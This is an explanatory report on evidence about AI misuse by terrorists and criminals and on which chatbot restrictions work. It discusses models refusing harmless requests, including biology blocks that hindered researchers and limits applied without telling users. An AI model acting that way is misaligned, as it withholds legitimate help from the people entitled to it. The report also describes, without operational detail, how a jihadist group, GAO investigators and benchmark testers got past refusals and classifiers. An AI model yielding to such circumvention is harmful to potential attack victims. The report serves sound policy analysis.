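The most detailed evidence about an organised group comes from Antonia Juelich, a researcher affiliated with Cambridge University. She conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of the Nigerian jihadist movement Boko Haram. They came from both of its rival factions, one of which is Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP). ADF Magazine, which covers African security, describes them as mid-level commanders and technical specialists who were last involved in 2024.

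HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports interviewees' claims that the group had used chatbots to identify captured military equipment, fix weapons and make its explosives more powerful. They said the group also asked for tactical advice and reviewed attacks to find out what had gone wrong. One former fighter recalled losing 60 of 200 men in an attack, and said the group had learned from AI that it sometimes made sense to send only 20.

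Foreign jihadists, some of them linked to Islamic State, came to the camps to teach selected commanders. Former ISWAP members described repeated sessions between 2023 and 2025, one of them for about 30 to 50 leaders and fighters. The trainers supplied laptops and explained how to question a chatbot and deal with refusals. Both factions then set up units to put commanders' questions to the chatbots and pass the answers back. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools.

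By contrast, Wells had called terrorists' adoption of AI slow and piecemeal, even in propaganda. An Islamic State branch used AI-generated news bulletins to claim attacks in 2024, but this did not become standard practice. In early 2025, AI-generated material appeared in only about 2% of posts on X by a range of British far-right groups and personalities. Wells doubted that cost or difficulty explained the slow uptake, since many of the tools are free and easy to use and organised criminals had adopted them faster. He suggested that terrorists might be satisfied with the methods they had. Subrahmanian (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, also expects gradual change, with AI making propaganda, recruitment and planning somewhat easier.

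Wells relied on public cases, which would reveal little about what happens in a camp in north-eastern Nigeria. Juelich's evidence on the speed of adoption is therefore better. She told the news agency AFP, in eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, that adoption had been "much faster, more extensive and more systematic than we thought". But in her study she does not measure how much AI improved the group's abilities, or claim that any attack would have been impossible without it. So she and Wells disagree much more about how widely terrorists use AI than about its effect.

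The interviewees' accounts of that effect are weak evidence. They were recalling events from months or years earlier, and may have exaggerated the importance of a technology that excited them. Nobody compared units that used AI with units that didn't. The foreign trainers were experienced jihadists, so they could also have produced the effect by passing on ordinary knowledge of bombs and tactics during the same visits. But members of two rival factions gave similar accounts, which makes it less likely that a few people invented the story.

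Boko Haram had also been fighting for well over a decade. It had weapons, explosives, recruits and territory, so it could use good advice immediately. Its case is therefore weak evidence of how much a chatbot would help a lone beginner, but it is a good reason to worry about groups that already have the other things an attack requires.

Some of the advice went badly wrong. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that ISWAP used AI to copy a motorcycle stunt from a film so that fighters could jump over trenches. Eighteen men died in training and eight managed the jump, which suggests that some fighters trusted AI too much. According to the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026), a former fighter told Juelich that AI is accurate, whereas "trial and error can kill you".

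Press accounts give different dates for the interviews. The Washington Examiner gives 2025 and 2026. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) gives 2023 and 2024, with some in 2025. A France 24 account, carried by the Maryland security centre MCAC as *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026), puts the most recent interviews in mid-2025. Whichever dates are right, the interviewees were mostly describing models and safeguards that companies have since replaced.

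ICCT takes Juelich's study to show how easily terrorists can get past every safeguard. HSToday reports more cautiously that the models sometimes refused, and that trained users with several accounts and outside help usually found a way round. Juelich did not test whether the same methods would work on current models. Her study is still good evidence that a refusal designed to discourage one casual user will not stop an organisation that can assign people to the problem.

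### What criminals tell each other

Wells thought AI had done more for organised crime than for terrorism, and that it had lowered the technical bar for some kinds of cybercrime. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, looked for signs of this in an archive of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels where cybercriminals meet. They selected 97,895 discussions that mentioned AI-related terms and began between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and December 2025. They read about 3,200 of these closely.

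They found a lot of excitement about AI but little sign that it had turned beginners into capable hackers. Many people asked for free access to "dark AI", chatbots that sellers advertised as having no restrictions, but hardly anyone described doing anything useful with one. The apparent developers of one product complained that the press had made it sound frightening, when it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". People who could already program said that ordinary chatbots saved them time, mainly on routine code. Beginners often could not tell what was wrong with the code they got.

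Most cybercriminals buy or copy ready-made scripts, or pay for a service that runs the attack for them, so being unable to program was not the bottleneck. The harder parts are finding victims, avoiding detection and getting the money out. AI made more difference in schemes that already depended on volume, such as junk websites, social media bots and some romance scams. Newcomers also valued the company of other hackers, which a chatbot could not replace.

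Hughes and colleagues later added discussions up to July 2026. From January onwards, many forum members began using Claude for programming, as ordinary software developers were doing. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it, and many people who finished a project with AI's help then couldn't make money from it.

AI companies' own reports describe more serious cases. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. It also described someone with little skill who had built and sold ransomware, software that locks victims' files until they pay. Anthropic judged that this person could not have made the core parts work without Claude. That November it reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude for most of the work in a spying campaign against about 30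 targets and had broken into a few of them.

Hughes and colleagues are sceptical of such reports. Companies and security firms rarely release the underlying data, and both can gain from presenting a small experiment as a major trend. They point out that the spies in Anthropic's account were automating widely available tools rather than inventing new ones, and they cite a critic who argued that many of the attempts failed. In its October 2025 threat report, OpenAI similarly found that attackers among its own users were mostly adding AI to old methods to work faster.

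Forum posts miss some activity too. Professional gangs and government hackers don't discuss their work on sites that anyone can join, and anyone with a profitable new technique has good reason to keep it secret. Hughes and colleagues reply that a real breakthrough would soon produce tools and tutorials for sale, as earlier ones did. Their argument is persuasive for ordinary cybercrime but less so for states, which don't need to sell anything.

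They found no credible account of anyone on the forums using AI to discover a new software flaw. But written testimony to the House Homeland Security Committee (June 2026), which drew on Google's threat reports, described criminals who had used AI to develop an exploit for a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. It was the only confirmed case the witness's organisation had seen, so it does not establish a trend. However, exploits are so easy to copy that a handful of successes could do more damage than thousands of frustrated beginners.

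The forums also provide some of the best evidence that safeguards work. From late 2024, members complained that tricks for getting past refusals were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. Some switched to open-weight models and found them slower and less useful. Hughes and colleagues concluded that restrictions add enough cost and trouble to keep many schemes from growing, though they won't stop a determined person. They suggest that prices could be used to measure this effect. In 2023 one seller charged a dollar for each fake nude image of a real person, and a customer would have had no reason to pay if a mainstream chatbot had made such images for free.

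### A covert test by the US government

In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released in November, reports that investigators got a workable attack plan from each. Two plans involved a vehicle bomb and two an attack on the electricity grid, and they included specific targets and timing. All four chatbots' safeguards reacted, for example by refusing, removing text or suspending an account, but the investigators got past them with common techniques. GAO then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

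Each plan took less than 12 hours. GAO acknowledged that the information "wasn't new", but said the chatbots had put it together in hours rather than weeks or months. That time saving is a form of uplift, even if a patient person could have found all the information without a chatbot.

Saving time can also lead to more attacks. Suppose, as an invented example, that a plotter has a 5% chance each week of giving up or coming to the attention of the police. About 60% of plotters would complete a plan that took ten weeks, compared with 99% if it took one day. If the weekly chance were 1%, about 90% would complete the ten-week plan, so the faster method would make much less difference. Planning at home on a computer is probably closer to the second case, unless the plotter has to ask other people for help.

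*AI and Bomb Plots*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, examines that last possibility. It distinguishes two ways future AI could increase the danger from bomb plots, by making plotters more skilled and by making them harder to catch. A chatbot could make them harder to catch by giving good advice on avoiding the police, or by replacing the experienced contacts plotters now have to approach, who are sometimes informants or already under surveillance. A test that measures only the quality of a plan would miss this effect.

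GAO's test had no control group, so it could not show how much time the chatbots saved. A better design would have given the same task to two groups of investigators with similar experience, one with chatbots and one with only a search engine. Experts could then have graded all the plans without knowing which group had produced them. If the search-engine group had needed three weeks, the chatbots would have saved nearly all of that time, but GAO's finding would be much less alarming if that group had needed only two days.

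It also matters that the investigators were professionals, who know what a useful plan looks like and when to press for more detail. GAO itself notes that the time needed could vary with the user's experience. The investigators also did not have to obtain explosives or carry out a plan. One of the grid plans used a method that people could think of without a chatbot. In December 2022, somebody shot at two electrical substations in North Carolina and cut off power to about 45,000 customers.

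### A benchmark of 27 models

Tech Against Terrorism tried to measure how often AI models help with terrorist requests. It tested 27 models with almost 2,500 prompts based on known terrorist methods. It says about a third of the responses gave usable help beyond what a web search easily finds. The models refused outright 57% of the time. In another 15% of responses, they began by refusing but then supplied the content.

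Summaries of this result differ. DW, the German broadcaster, reports that 32% of queries produced usable information, which matches the original. ICCT writes that a third of the models gave helpful responses, but a third of responses could mean that nine models always helped and 18 never did, or that all 27 helped a third of the time. In October, CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reported that three in five models failed a safety test in newer research by the same group. That figure is a share of models, not responses, so it does not show that responses had become nearly twice as dangerous.

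The average also includes two open-weight models that had been stripped of their safety training, which complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If every model got the same number of prompts, and all of that compliance counted as usable help, the average for the other 25 models would be a little over a quarter. Those 25 also varied widely. Claude and the open-weight model Falcon3 ranked safest, and two models from the French company Mistral ranked least safe. Whether a model was open-weight did not by itself predict how safe it was.

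Tech Against Terrorism calls its results a conservative minimum. It asked each question only once, in English, and covered 26 of the 151 kinds of misuse on its list. A persistent user could presumably get more. Even in single questions, presenting a request differently without changing its technical content raised compliance from 17% to 42%.

However, the benchmark does not measure uplift as the laboratory trials did, because nobody tried to use the answers. The claim that a response went beyond a web search is a judgement about the text, and the trials found that good answers often did little to help beginners with laboratory work. The benchmark is more useful for comparing models or finding topics that a company has overlooked. Models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about knives, obtaining firearms and improvised chemical weapons. Refusing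 to discuss knives probably protects very few people, since nearly everyone owns one and knows how to use it, but the low refusal rate for chemical weapons is more worrying.

The two altered models show that one company's refusal can do little to stop someone willing to switch. Criminals on forums who switched to open-weight models got slower and worse output, which may be why so many kept trying to get round the restrictions on mainstream chatbots. But they mostly wanted working code, and a weaker model may be good enough for a would-be attacker who needs only a few pages of text.

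## Restricting information compared with restricting materials

Legislators tried to restrict dangerous books and websites long before chatbots existed, and they have also tried controlling ingredients instead of instructions. Researchers have rarely measured how either approach changed the number of attacks, but the record does show whom each kind of control affects and how people respond.

### Laws against teaching and keeping instructions

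Senator Feinstein proposed a ban on bomb-making instruction in 1995, but Congress did not pass it until 1999, partly because of concerns about free speech. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court had ruled that the government may punish people for advocating crime only if they mean to provoke it imminently and are likely to succeed. Courts have given less protection to people who knowingly help with a specific crime, as the Congressional Research Service explains, so the ban depends on what the distributor intends or knows. Offenders face up to 20 years in prison. The law was meant to punish people who train attackers. It did little to make instructions scarce, because ordinary manuals stayed legal.

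Prison sentences can be long. Marlonn Hicks got 15 years for distributing information on explosives (Department of Justice, *Indiana Man Sentenced to 15 Years for Distributing Information on Explosives*). Christopher Arthur, an Army veteran who sold bomb-making manuals, got 25 years for possessing unregistered weapons and teaching someone to make bombs to kill police officers (Army Times, 2024). But cases are rare. TRAC, which compiles federal court records, counted 12 prosecutions in fiscal 2026 up to June under all of section 842, which also covers offences such as dealing in explosives without a licence.

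Arthur's pupil was an FBI informant, so that lesson could not have led to an attack. Arthur's conviction may have prevented later attacks. No published study appears to have tested whether the ban reduced bombings, and an effect from so few cases would be hard to detect.

British law goes further than this. Section 58 of the *Terrorism Act 2000* makes it a crime to collect or possess information "of a kind likely to be useful" to a terrorist without a reasonable excuse. An amendment extended the offence to viewing such material online. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the person was planning anything, but the courts have held that the information must by its nature call for an explanation, which excludes things like train timetables.

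The offence lets the police step in before a plot is complete. The prison assessments from England and Wales give some support for intervening early, since most of the offenders who had quietly looked up methods or targets had planned or committed an attack. But people who read a manual and did nothing are rarely assessed in prison, so the share of all readers who plan or commit an attack must be far lower. The Home Office's *Operation of police powers under the Terrorism Act 2000 and subsequent legislation* (2026) counts arrests and court proceedings, which don't show how many attacks the police prevented. Comparing the years before and after the act would not help much either, because it came into force in February 2001, seven months before the September 11 attacks changed both the threat and the police response.

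Chatbots complicate a law based on possession. Computer Weekly reports that Jonathan Hall, the lawyer who reviews Britain's terrorism legislation for the government, has said that a chatbot could remove the need to download instructions, but that its practical value to terrorists is an open question. If he is right about downloads, the police will find fewer manuals on suspects' computers, though they may find chatbot conversations instead. In *The Terrorism Acts in 2023*, Hall (2025) examined seven kinds of harm that terrorists might cause with generative AI and concluded that radicalisation by chatbots was the hardest for the law to deal with.

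Victims can also sue the publisher. In 1993 a hired killer murdered three people in Maryland after buying a manual on contract killing from Paladin Press, and he followed much of its advice. The victims' relatives sued, and in *Rice v. Paladin* (1997) a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment did not protect the publisher, which had conceded for the purposes of the case that it meant to help criminals. Paladin settled in 1999 and withdrew the book.

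The suit was meant to compensate the families and to make publishers more careful. It could not recall the roughly 13,000 copies already sold, and the text soon appeared online. Nobody seems to have measured an effect on murder. Any effect would be tiny, because even if several of the 13,000 buyers became killers, nearly all of them killed no one. The case is a poor guide to how courts would treat AI companies, which are unlikely to concede that they intend to help criminals.

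### Removing extremist material from platforms

Platforms remove terrorist material to make it harder for groups to recruit and pass on instructions. Since 2022, EU law has required them to take it down within an hour of an official order. Most research on removals has measured what happened online. Maura Conway and colleagues found that by 2017 Twitter was suspending many Islamic State supporters within days of their joining. Their community there shrank, and many moved to the messaging service Telegram, where they reached fewer outsiders. In November 2019 Telegram also removed large numbers of their accounts and channels, and supporters scattered across smaller services. The removals displaced supporters to other services, but they lost some of their audience with each move.

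Evidence about violence is much scarcer, and the best of it concerns hateful posts. In 2018 Germany began enforcing a law that threatened to fine large platforms if they didn't remove illegal posts quickly. The economists Rafael Jiménez Durán, Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz compared places with more and less far-right social media use, before and after the law. Hate crimes against refugees fell by about 1% for each standard deviation of far-right social media use. The effect is small, but the researchers measured actual crimes and had a comparison group, which no one has done for the laws on instructions. The law probably reduced people's motive to attack refugees, since such attacks take no special knowledge. The study therefore supports removing propaganda more than withholding instructions.

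### Explosive ingredients

Someone with complete instructions still has to get the ingredients. In early 2011 Khalid Aldawsari, a student in Texas, already had bomb-making instructions, so it was too late for restrictions on information to help. He also had a list of possible targets and most of what he needed. A chemical company found his order for the last ingredient suspicious and told the FBI, which arrested him before he could make a bomb.

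Europe has the most extensive controls of this kind. Under EU Regulation 2019/1148, which took effect in February 2021, members of the public cannot buy the most dangerous ingredients above set strengths without a licence, and some countries issue no licences. Sellers, including online marketplaces, must report suspicious purchases within 24 hours. The regulation replaced weaker rules that had applied since 2014. The European Commission's evaluation of those rules found fewer of the restricted products on sale and more reports of suspicious purchases. It also found that countries applied the rules unevenly and that many online sellers did not know their duties.

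The attackers in Paris in 2015, Brussels in 2016 and Manchester in 2017 all used homemade explosives while the earlier rules were in force. The controls clearly had gaps, but they may still have been useful, since the number of people who tried to buy ingredients and gave up is unknown. The Commission's findings cover sales and reports, and don't isolate any effect of the controls on attacks.

A committee of the US National Academies studied the same problem in 2018 and found that American controls focused on manufacturers and large distributors, leaving gaps in shops and online sales. It considered banning sales to the public, licensing buyers and keeping a register of them, but recommended none of these and asked the government for a more rigorous analysis first. Many of the ingredients have ordinary uses in homes and on farms, so the disadvantages of a ban are easy to see. The benefits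 are harder to judge because the attacks a ban is meant to prevent might never have happened anyway.

Bombers do adapt to restrictions on materials. When the British authorities restricted certain ingredients in Northern Ireland in the 1970s, the Provisional IRA switched to other products and went on bombing for two more decades. Its experienced bomb-makers could work out substitutes, which a lone beginner usually can't do. An attacker who gives up on a bomb may also use a knife or a vehicle instead. That usually saves lives, but a vehicle attack can also kill many people. In July 2016, a man in Nice killed 86 people with a lorry.

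The evidence that controls on ingredients reduce attacks is therefore not much better than the evidence for the laws on instructions. The strongest results for means restriction come from research on suicide, where the change in Britain's gas supply affected nearly every home. Controls on ingredients do have practical advantages over controls on information, because they still work when the instructions are widely known, and a buyer usually has to give the seller a name, a payment card or a delivery address.

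### Screening orders for DNA

Biology has a similar checkpoint. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Members of the main industry group have agreed to do this, and they estimate that they account for about 80% of the world's DNA-making capacity. Screening is meant to stop people from obtaining parts of a dangerous organism that they could not get otherwise. There is no publicly known case of screening preventing an attack, but so few groups have tried to make biological weapons that there may have been no attacks to prevent.

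Tests are the only available evidence, and they have revealed serious gaps in screening. In one test that the FBI approved, researchers including Kevin Esvelt placed orders that they thought screening should have stopped. They reported in 2024 that 36 of 38 companies had filled them. The industry group objected that the orders came from a respectable biosecurity organisation, so a company that checked its customer had good reason to ship. That is a fair point about this customer, but checking a customer's reputation would not have stopped Bruce Ivins, if investigators were right about him.

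AI has created another gap in screening. In 2025, researchers showed that protein-design software could produce variants of dangerous proteins that screening tools did not reliably catch, and the tools' makers then issued patches. Horvitz (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, retested four patched tools on a harder version of the problem. Two performed robustly without further changes, exceeding American guidelines, and the other two improved after upgrades. Horvitz still thinks that screening will need new approaches as design software improves. Software predictions also do not establish that the designed proteins would work in a living organism, so the tests are better evidence of how well screening works than of how dangerous the designs are.

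The repair was possible because a small number of companies could all update their tools. Nobody can make a similar fix to instructions once they are public.

RAND analysts reached a similar view in August 2026, according to ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026). They thought restricting both information and materials might stop a lone attacker with little training, but that governments would mostly get round the restrictions and would have to be deterred instead. They considered only events at least about ten times as bad as the COVID-19 pandemic, and proposed nine overlapping defences because they did not expect any single one to be enough.

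### How soon open-weight models catch up

An AI company's refusal matters less once a model without that company's restrictions can give the same help. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimated how far open-weight models trail closed ones by finding the day a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's overall test score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

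Other measures give somewhat longer gaps. Epoch AI puts the average lag of the best open-weight models since January 2026 at four months. For computer security, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores closed models had reached six or seven months earlier. A general score is an imperfect guide to any particular danger, and a model that does well on tests may still be less useful in practice, as many criminals on the underground forums complained. The largest open-weight models also need expensive hardware, though anyone can rent access to them.

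The delay applies to each new ability as it appears. Open-weight models have presumably long since outscored, overall, the mid-2025 models that novices used in the laboratory trial. A company that now refuses to give help of that quality withholds it mainly from people who won't try another model. Refusing help that depends on the newest abilities restricts access more, but only for a few months.

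The value of those months depends on how quickly defenders can use them. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to selected defenders instead of releasing it to everyone, because it could build complete exploits by itself. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that these defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in important software in the five months before GLM-5.3 arrived with similar abilities and few protections. Fasano and colleagues were writing for Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that its caution worked. Finding a flaw also does not fix it, though software makers can repair a great deal in five months.

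Defenders can do much less about biological threats in that time. According to ScholarPeer, the RAND analysts expect the hardest of their nine defences to take more than four years to build. If open-weight models stay about four months behind, refusals alone cannot delay access long enough to build it.

Users can get round the safeguards on any model, and the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers can guarantee them even less once a model's weights are public. The institute, part of the British government, also tested a different protection, leaving dangerous material out of the training data. In open-weight protein models, this weakened the targeted ability and left others largely intact, but the protection did not necessarily survive further training.

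### Rebuilding a withheld tool

Some developers of specialised biological software publish a description of a tool but keep its code private, to protect their business or to prevent misuse. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute and SecureBio tested how well keeping the code private works. Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *ReproBAIT*, gave four AI coding agents the training data for three tools, 12 hours and one graphics processor, but no internet access. The agents also got the full scientific paper about the tool in half of the attempts, and only the abstract in the other half. Two of the agents used open-weight models.

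The researchers scored each rebuilt tool on one measure, as a percentage of the original's performance.

| Tool | Average score from the abstract | Average score from the full paper | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer of small molecules, code withheld | 100.9% | 99.8% | $12.73 |
| Designer of protein sequences, code public | 84.5% | 92.2% | $19.22 |
| Generator of protein structures, code public | No clear success | No clear success | $31.24 |

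The agents matched the withheld tool almost every time, for about the price of a meal. But the test measured whether the molecules were chemically valid, which is a low bar, and nobody tested whether they would do anything useful. The agents also did not have to reproduce everything the tool does.

On the most complex tool, one agent submitted a list of known protein structures instead of a working model. The original training code also failed within the 12 hours, so the agents may have lacked time or computing power as much as ability, and their failure may not last.

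They may also have used public code memorized during training. An automated check found clear or suggestive signs of this in 17 of 24 attempts at the protein sequence tool, but in only 3 of 24 attempts at the withheld one. Memorization is therefore a less likely explanation for the withheld tool's result, which matters most for secrecy.

According to the AI Security Institute's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026), developers' controls on access to their tools may fail if outsiders can rebuild the tools from limited public information. Publishing only an abstract would not have helped much here, since the full paper added nothing for the first tool and about eight points for the second. However, the agents also had the training data, which played a role similar to that of the ingredients for a bomb. Muthupandiyan and colleagues suggest more work on controlling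 such data. Their experiment did not test how far an agent would get without it, which is what a developer deciding what to withhold most needs to know.

### What an imperfect barrier can still do

Supporters of refusals can accept all of this and still argue that an incomplete barrier is useful. Some people will not bother to look further, as Clarke's work on crime suggests. Others lose time, although the professionals in the GAO test lost very little. The argument is strongest for people who act on impulse, such as teenagers experimenting with explosives, and weakest for organisations such as Boko Haram.

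A request can also reveal what somebody intends. A company can see what its chatbot's users ask, keep a record and call the police, whereas nobody was alerted when someone read a printed manual. In August 2025 OpenAI said that its staff review conversations in which users appear to be planning to hurt others, and that it may report an imminent threat.

In the best documented case, such a warning went unused. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 because of conversations about gun violence. Staff discussed contacting the police but judged that they had seen no credible and imminent plan, and the company contacted them only after the attack. It later disclosed that the attacker had opened a second account. OpenAI has since loosened its criteria for reporting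 accounts to the police and said that it would have reported the first account under the new criteria.

The ban by itself achieved little, because the attacker only had to open another account. A report to the police might have achieved more. They already knew the household, and had once taken guns from the home and later returned them. Another warning might have changed how they saw the danger, or they might have filed it without acting.

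Ingredient controls can fail in the same way. Norwegian customs officers gave the security service a list of people who had bought chemicals from a Polish company. The list included Anders Breivik, but the service did not follow up the lead before his attacks in 2011. In Aldawsari's case, the FBI did investigate a single unusual order to his supplier for one ingredient.

A lower threshold for reporting would flag more plotters and many more innocent people. Suppose, with invented figures, that a billion people use chatbots and 100 of them are planning an attack. A filter that catches 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags one user in 100,000 would give the police 90 real warnings and about 10,000 false ones. Human reviewers can remove many of the false alarms, but they have to judge from text whether someone is angry, writing fiction or planning a murder. OpenAI's staff faced roughly that judgement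 in June 2025.

Chat records have been more clearly useful after an attack. Police in Las Vegas used them to reconstruct how the man behind the January 2025 explosion had planned it. In October 2025 federal prosecutors charged Jonathan Rinderknecht with starting the blaze that became the Palisades Fire, which killed 12 people in Los Angeles. Their evidence included an image of a burning city that he had asked ChatGPT to make months earlier and his question to it about who is to blame when a cigarette starts a fire. He pleaded not guilty. Neither man seems to have needed the chatbot's information to do what investigators say he did, so a refusal would probably not have prevented the explosion or the fire.

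This creates a conflict between refusing and detecting. A user who is refused may switch to an open-weight model on a private computer, where no company sees the next question. The company might have learned more by giving a harmless answer and monitoring the account. There are no public data on how often people switch after a refusal, or how often a company's report has stopped an attack, so nobody can yet say which policy would protect more people.

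Controls on materials can fill part of that gap. A biology question, a DNA order and an equipment purchase may each look innocent to a company that sees only one. ScholarPeer reports that the RAND analysts want AI companies, DNA suppliers and government agencies to share warning signs for this reason. Such a system would expose many innocent customers to scrutiny. It would also miss the conversations of anyone who used a private model, but a person who needed made-to-order DNA would still have to buy it from someone.

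## Which AI restrictions the evidence supports

In November 2026 Anthropic released a single model under two names. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards in biology and computer security. Claude Mythos 5.2 has looser safeguards, and according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations doing beneficial work in either field can apply to use it. Access by application lets a company withhold dangerous help from most people while still providing it to some biologists and security engineers. The value of a restriction still depends on how much harm it prevents and how many legitimate users it hinders.

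### What companies restrict at the end of 2026

The broadest restrictions are written rules. OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, forbid using its models to develop or obtain weapons, for terrorism or other violence, or to promote suicide or self-harm. Google's policy has similar bans but allows exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic work. These exceptions are hard to apply because the model has to judge from a few lines of text whether, for example, someone is really making a documentary.

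Companies enforce the rules partly by training models to refuse and partly through a system prompt, which is instructions the model receives before the user's first message. The prompt can make a large difference. Anthropic found that Fable 5, released in June 2026, handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models, and largely fixed the problem by rewriting the system prompt in its consumer app. A company that builds Fable into its own product has to write its own system prompt.

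AI companies also use classifiers in biology and computer security, the fields where they most fear a catastrophe. Classifiers are smaller AI systems that check for requests the model should not answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a probe that monitors the model's internal activity in every conversation. The probe passes anything that looks related to computer security to a second AI model, which helps decide whether to block it.

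When a classifier blocks a request to Fable, the user usually gets an answer from an older, less capable model. This fallback applies the idea of marginal risk within one company, because the user loses only what the newer model would have added. On hacking tests, the classifiers intervened so consistently that Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like its fallback, Claude Opus 4.8.

Anthropic also tries to block the skills that help attackers more than defenders. It let Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 help any user look for flaws in source code, the text that programmers write, but not in compiled programs, the form in which most software reaches customers. A company defending its own software has the source code, and an attacker often doesn't. The distinction is rough, though, because anyone can read the source code of open-source software. Anthropic gives less capable models lighter safeguards.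 Claude Sonnet 5, for example, got protections like those on older Opus models because it is much worse at hacking than Mythos 5.

People with a professional need can ask for more access. Anthropic has separate verification programmes for life scientists and security specialists, and OpenAI began a similar one for security work, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026.

Outsiders cannot easily tell what would make a company tighten or relax these restrictions. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with Anthropic that its newest model cannot yet replace rare biological experts. In one exercise, no team using the model scored above three out of ten for feasibility. But he complained that the company had not said clearly what result would have changed its mind.

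### What the restrictions cost legitimate users

Anthropic measures wrongful refusals with harmless requests on sensitive subjects, in seven languages. It also measures how often models respond safely to harmful requests.

| Model | Harmless requests refused: no system prompt | Harmless requests refused: consumer app | Harmful requests handled safely: no system prompt | Harmful requests handled safely: consumer app |
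|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% | 96.67% | 99.20% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% | 96.94% | 99.54% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% | 94.67% | 99.53% |

A company can reduce wrongful refusals and harmful answers at the same time. In the consumer app, Fable 5.1 refused less than a quarter as many harmless requests as Sonnet 5 and also gave fewer harmful answers. But any one model still involves a trade-off between the two. Suppose people send Fable 5.1 a million requests on sensitive subjects, and one in 1,000 is harmful. The app's system prompt would prevent about 49 harmful answers and cause about 3,400 wrongful refusals, or about 70 for each harmful answer prevented. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what people would have done with the 49 answers.

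Some of the answers that Anthropic counts as harmful might have helped. In one example, the model declined to give the dose of a drug but described how to make an injection safer. Someone who was going to inject anyway could be better off with that advice than with a refusal. Anthropic says it grades strictly and that many of the answers it marked as failures discouraged drug use.

Anthropic also ran these tests without the classifiers, so anyone who looks only at the table could underestimate how often users ran into a safeguard. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Fable 5's safeguards at launch intervened in less than 5% of sessions on average. This isn't a rate of wrongful refusals, because some of those interventions were justified and most users still got an answer from the older model.

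Fable 5's restrictions affected biologists most. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company chose to launch the model with almost all biology questions blocked rather than delay it for weeks or months to refine the classifier. According to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), users reported that harmless requests triggered the safeguards and that some sessions stopped mid-task. In August, Anthropic retrained the classifier with more detailed rules and cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. If the new version still catches dangerous requests, as the company reports, most of the original blocks did not prevent any harm.

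Even after that change, questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 therefore wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Such research is hard to separate from dangerous work. For example, scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, from toxic components of snake venom, and a classifier that blocked all work on toxins would have blocked their research.

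Security safeguards hinder programmers even when their work has nothing to do with hacking. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the software blogger paddo (2026) noticed that, in Anthropic's own results, its two 5.1 models, which are identical except for their safeguards, scored 5.1 points apart on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. The difference came from safeguards interrupting tasks that had no security content.

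Safeguards can also hinder independent checks of AI companies' claims. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to the older model. On ProgramBench, a programming test, it fell back to the older model 100% of the time.

A safeguard does more damage if users don't know about it. A researcher who sees a refusal can use another model, but one who doesn't know the answer was weakened may build an experiment on it. When Fable 5 was released, it limited some requests about developing advanced AI without notifying the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Fortune, 2026). The company later apologised and made the limits visible.

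Companies don't seem to publish counts of wrongful refusals by occupation, so nobody can say how often they affect journalists or historians. These users are easy to confuse with people who want to misuse information on the same subjects. In tests, the 5.1 model was slightly more willing than its predecessor to speak as an extremist when the user gave an academic or historical reason. A model trained to distrust such reasons would also refuse some people who really were studying extremism.

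Wrongly refusing to help people in distress can do much worse than waste their time. Someone who asks a chatbot how to cope with suicidal thoughts and gets a refusal might not ask anyone else.

### A break-even rule

A restriction is worth having when its expected benefit is greater than its cost:

Δp × H > N × c

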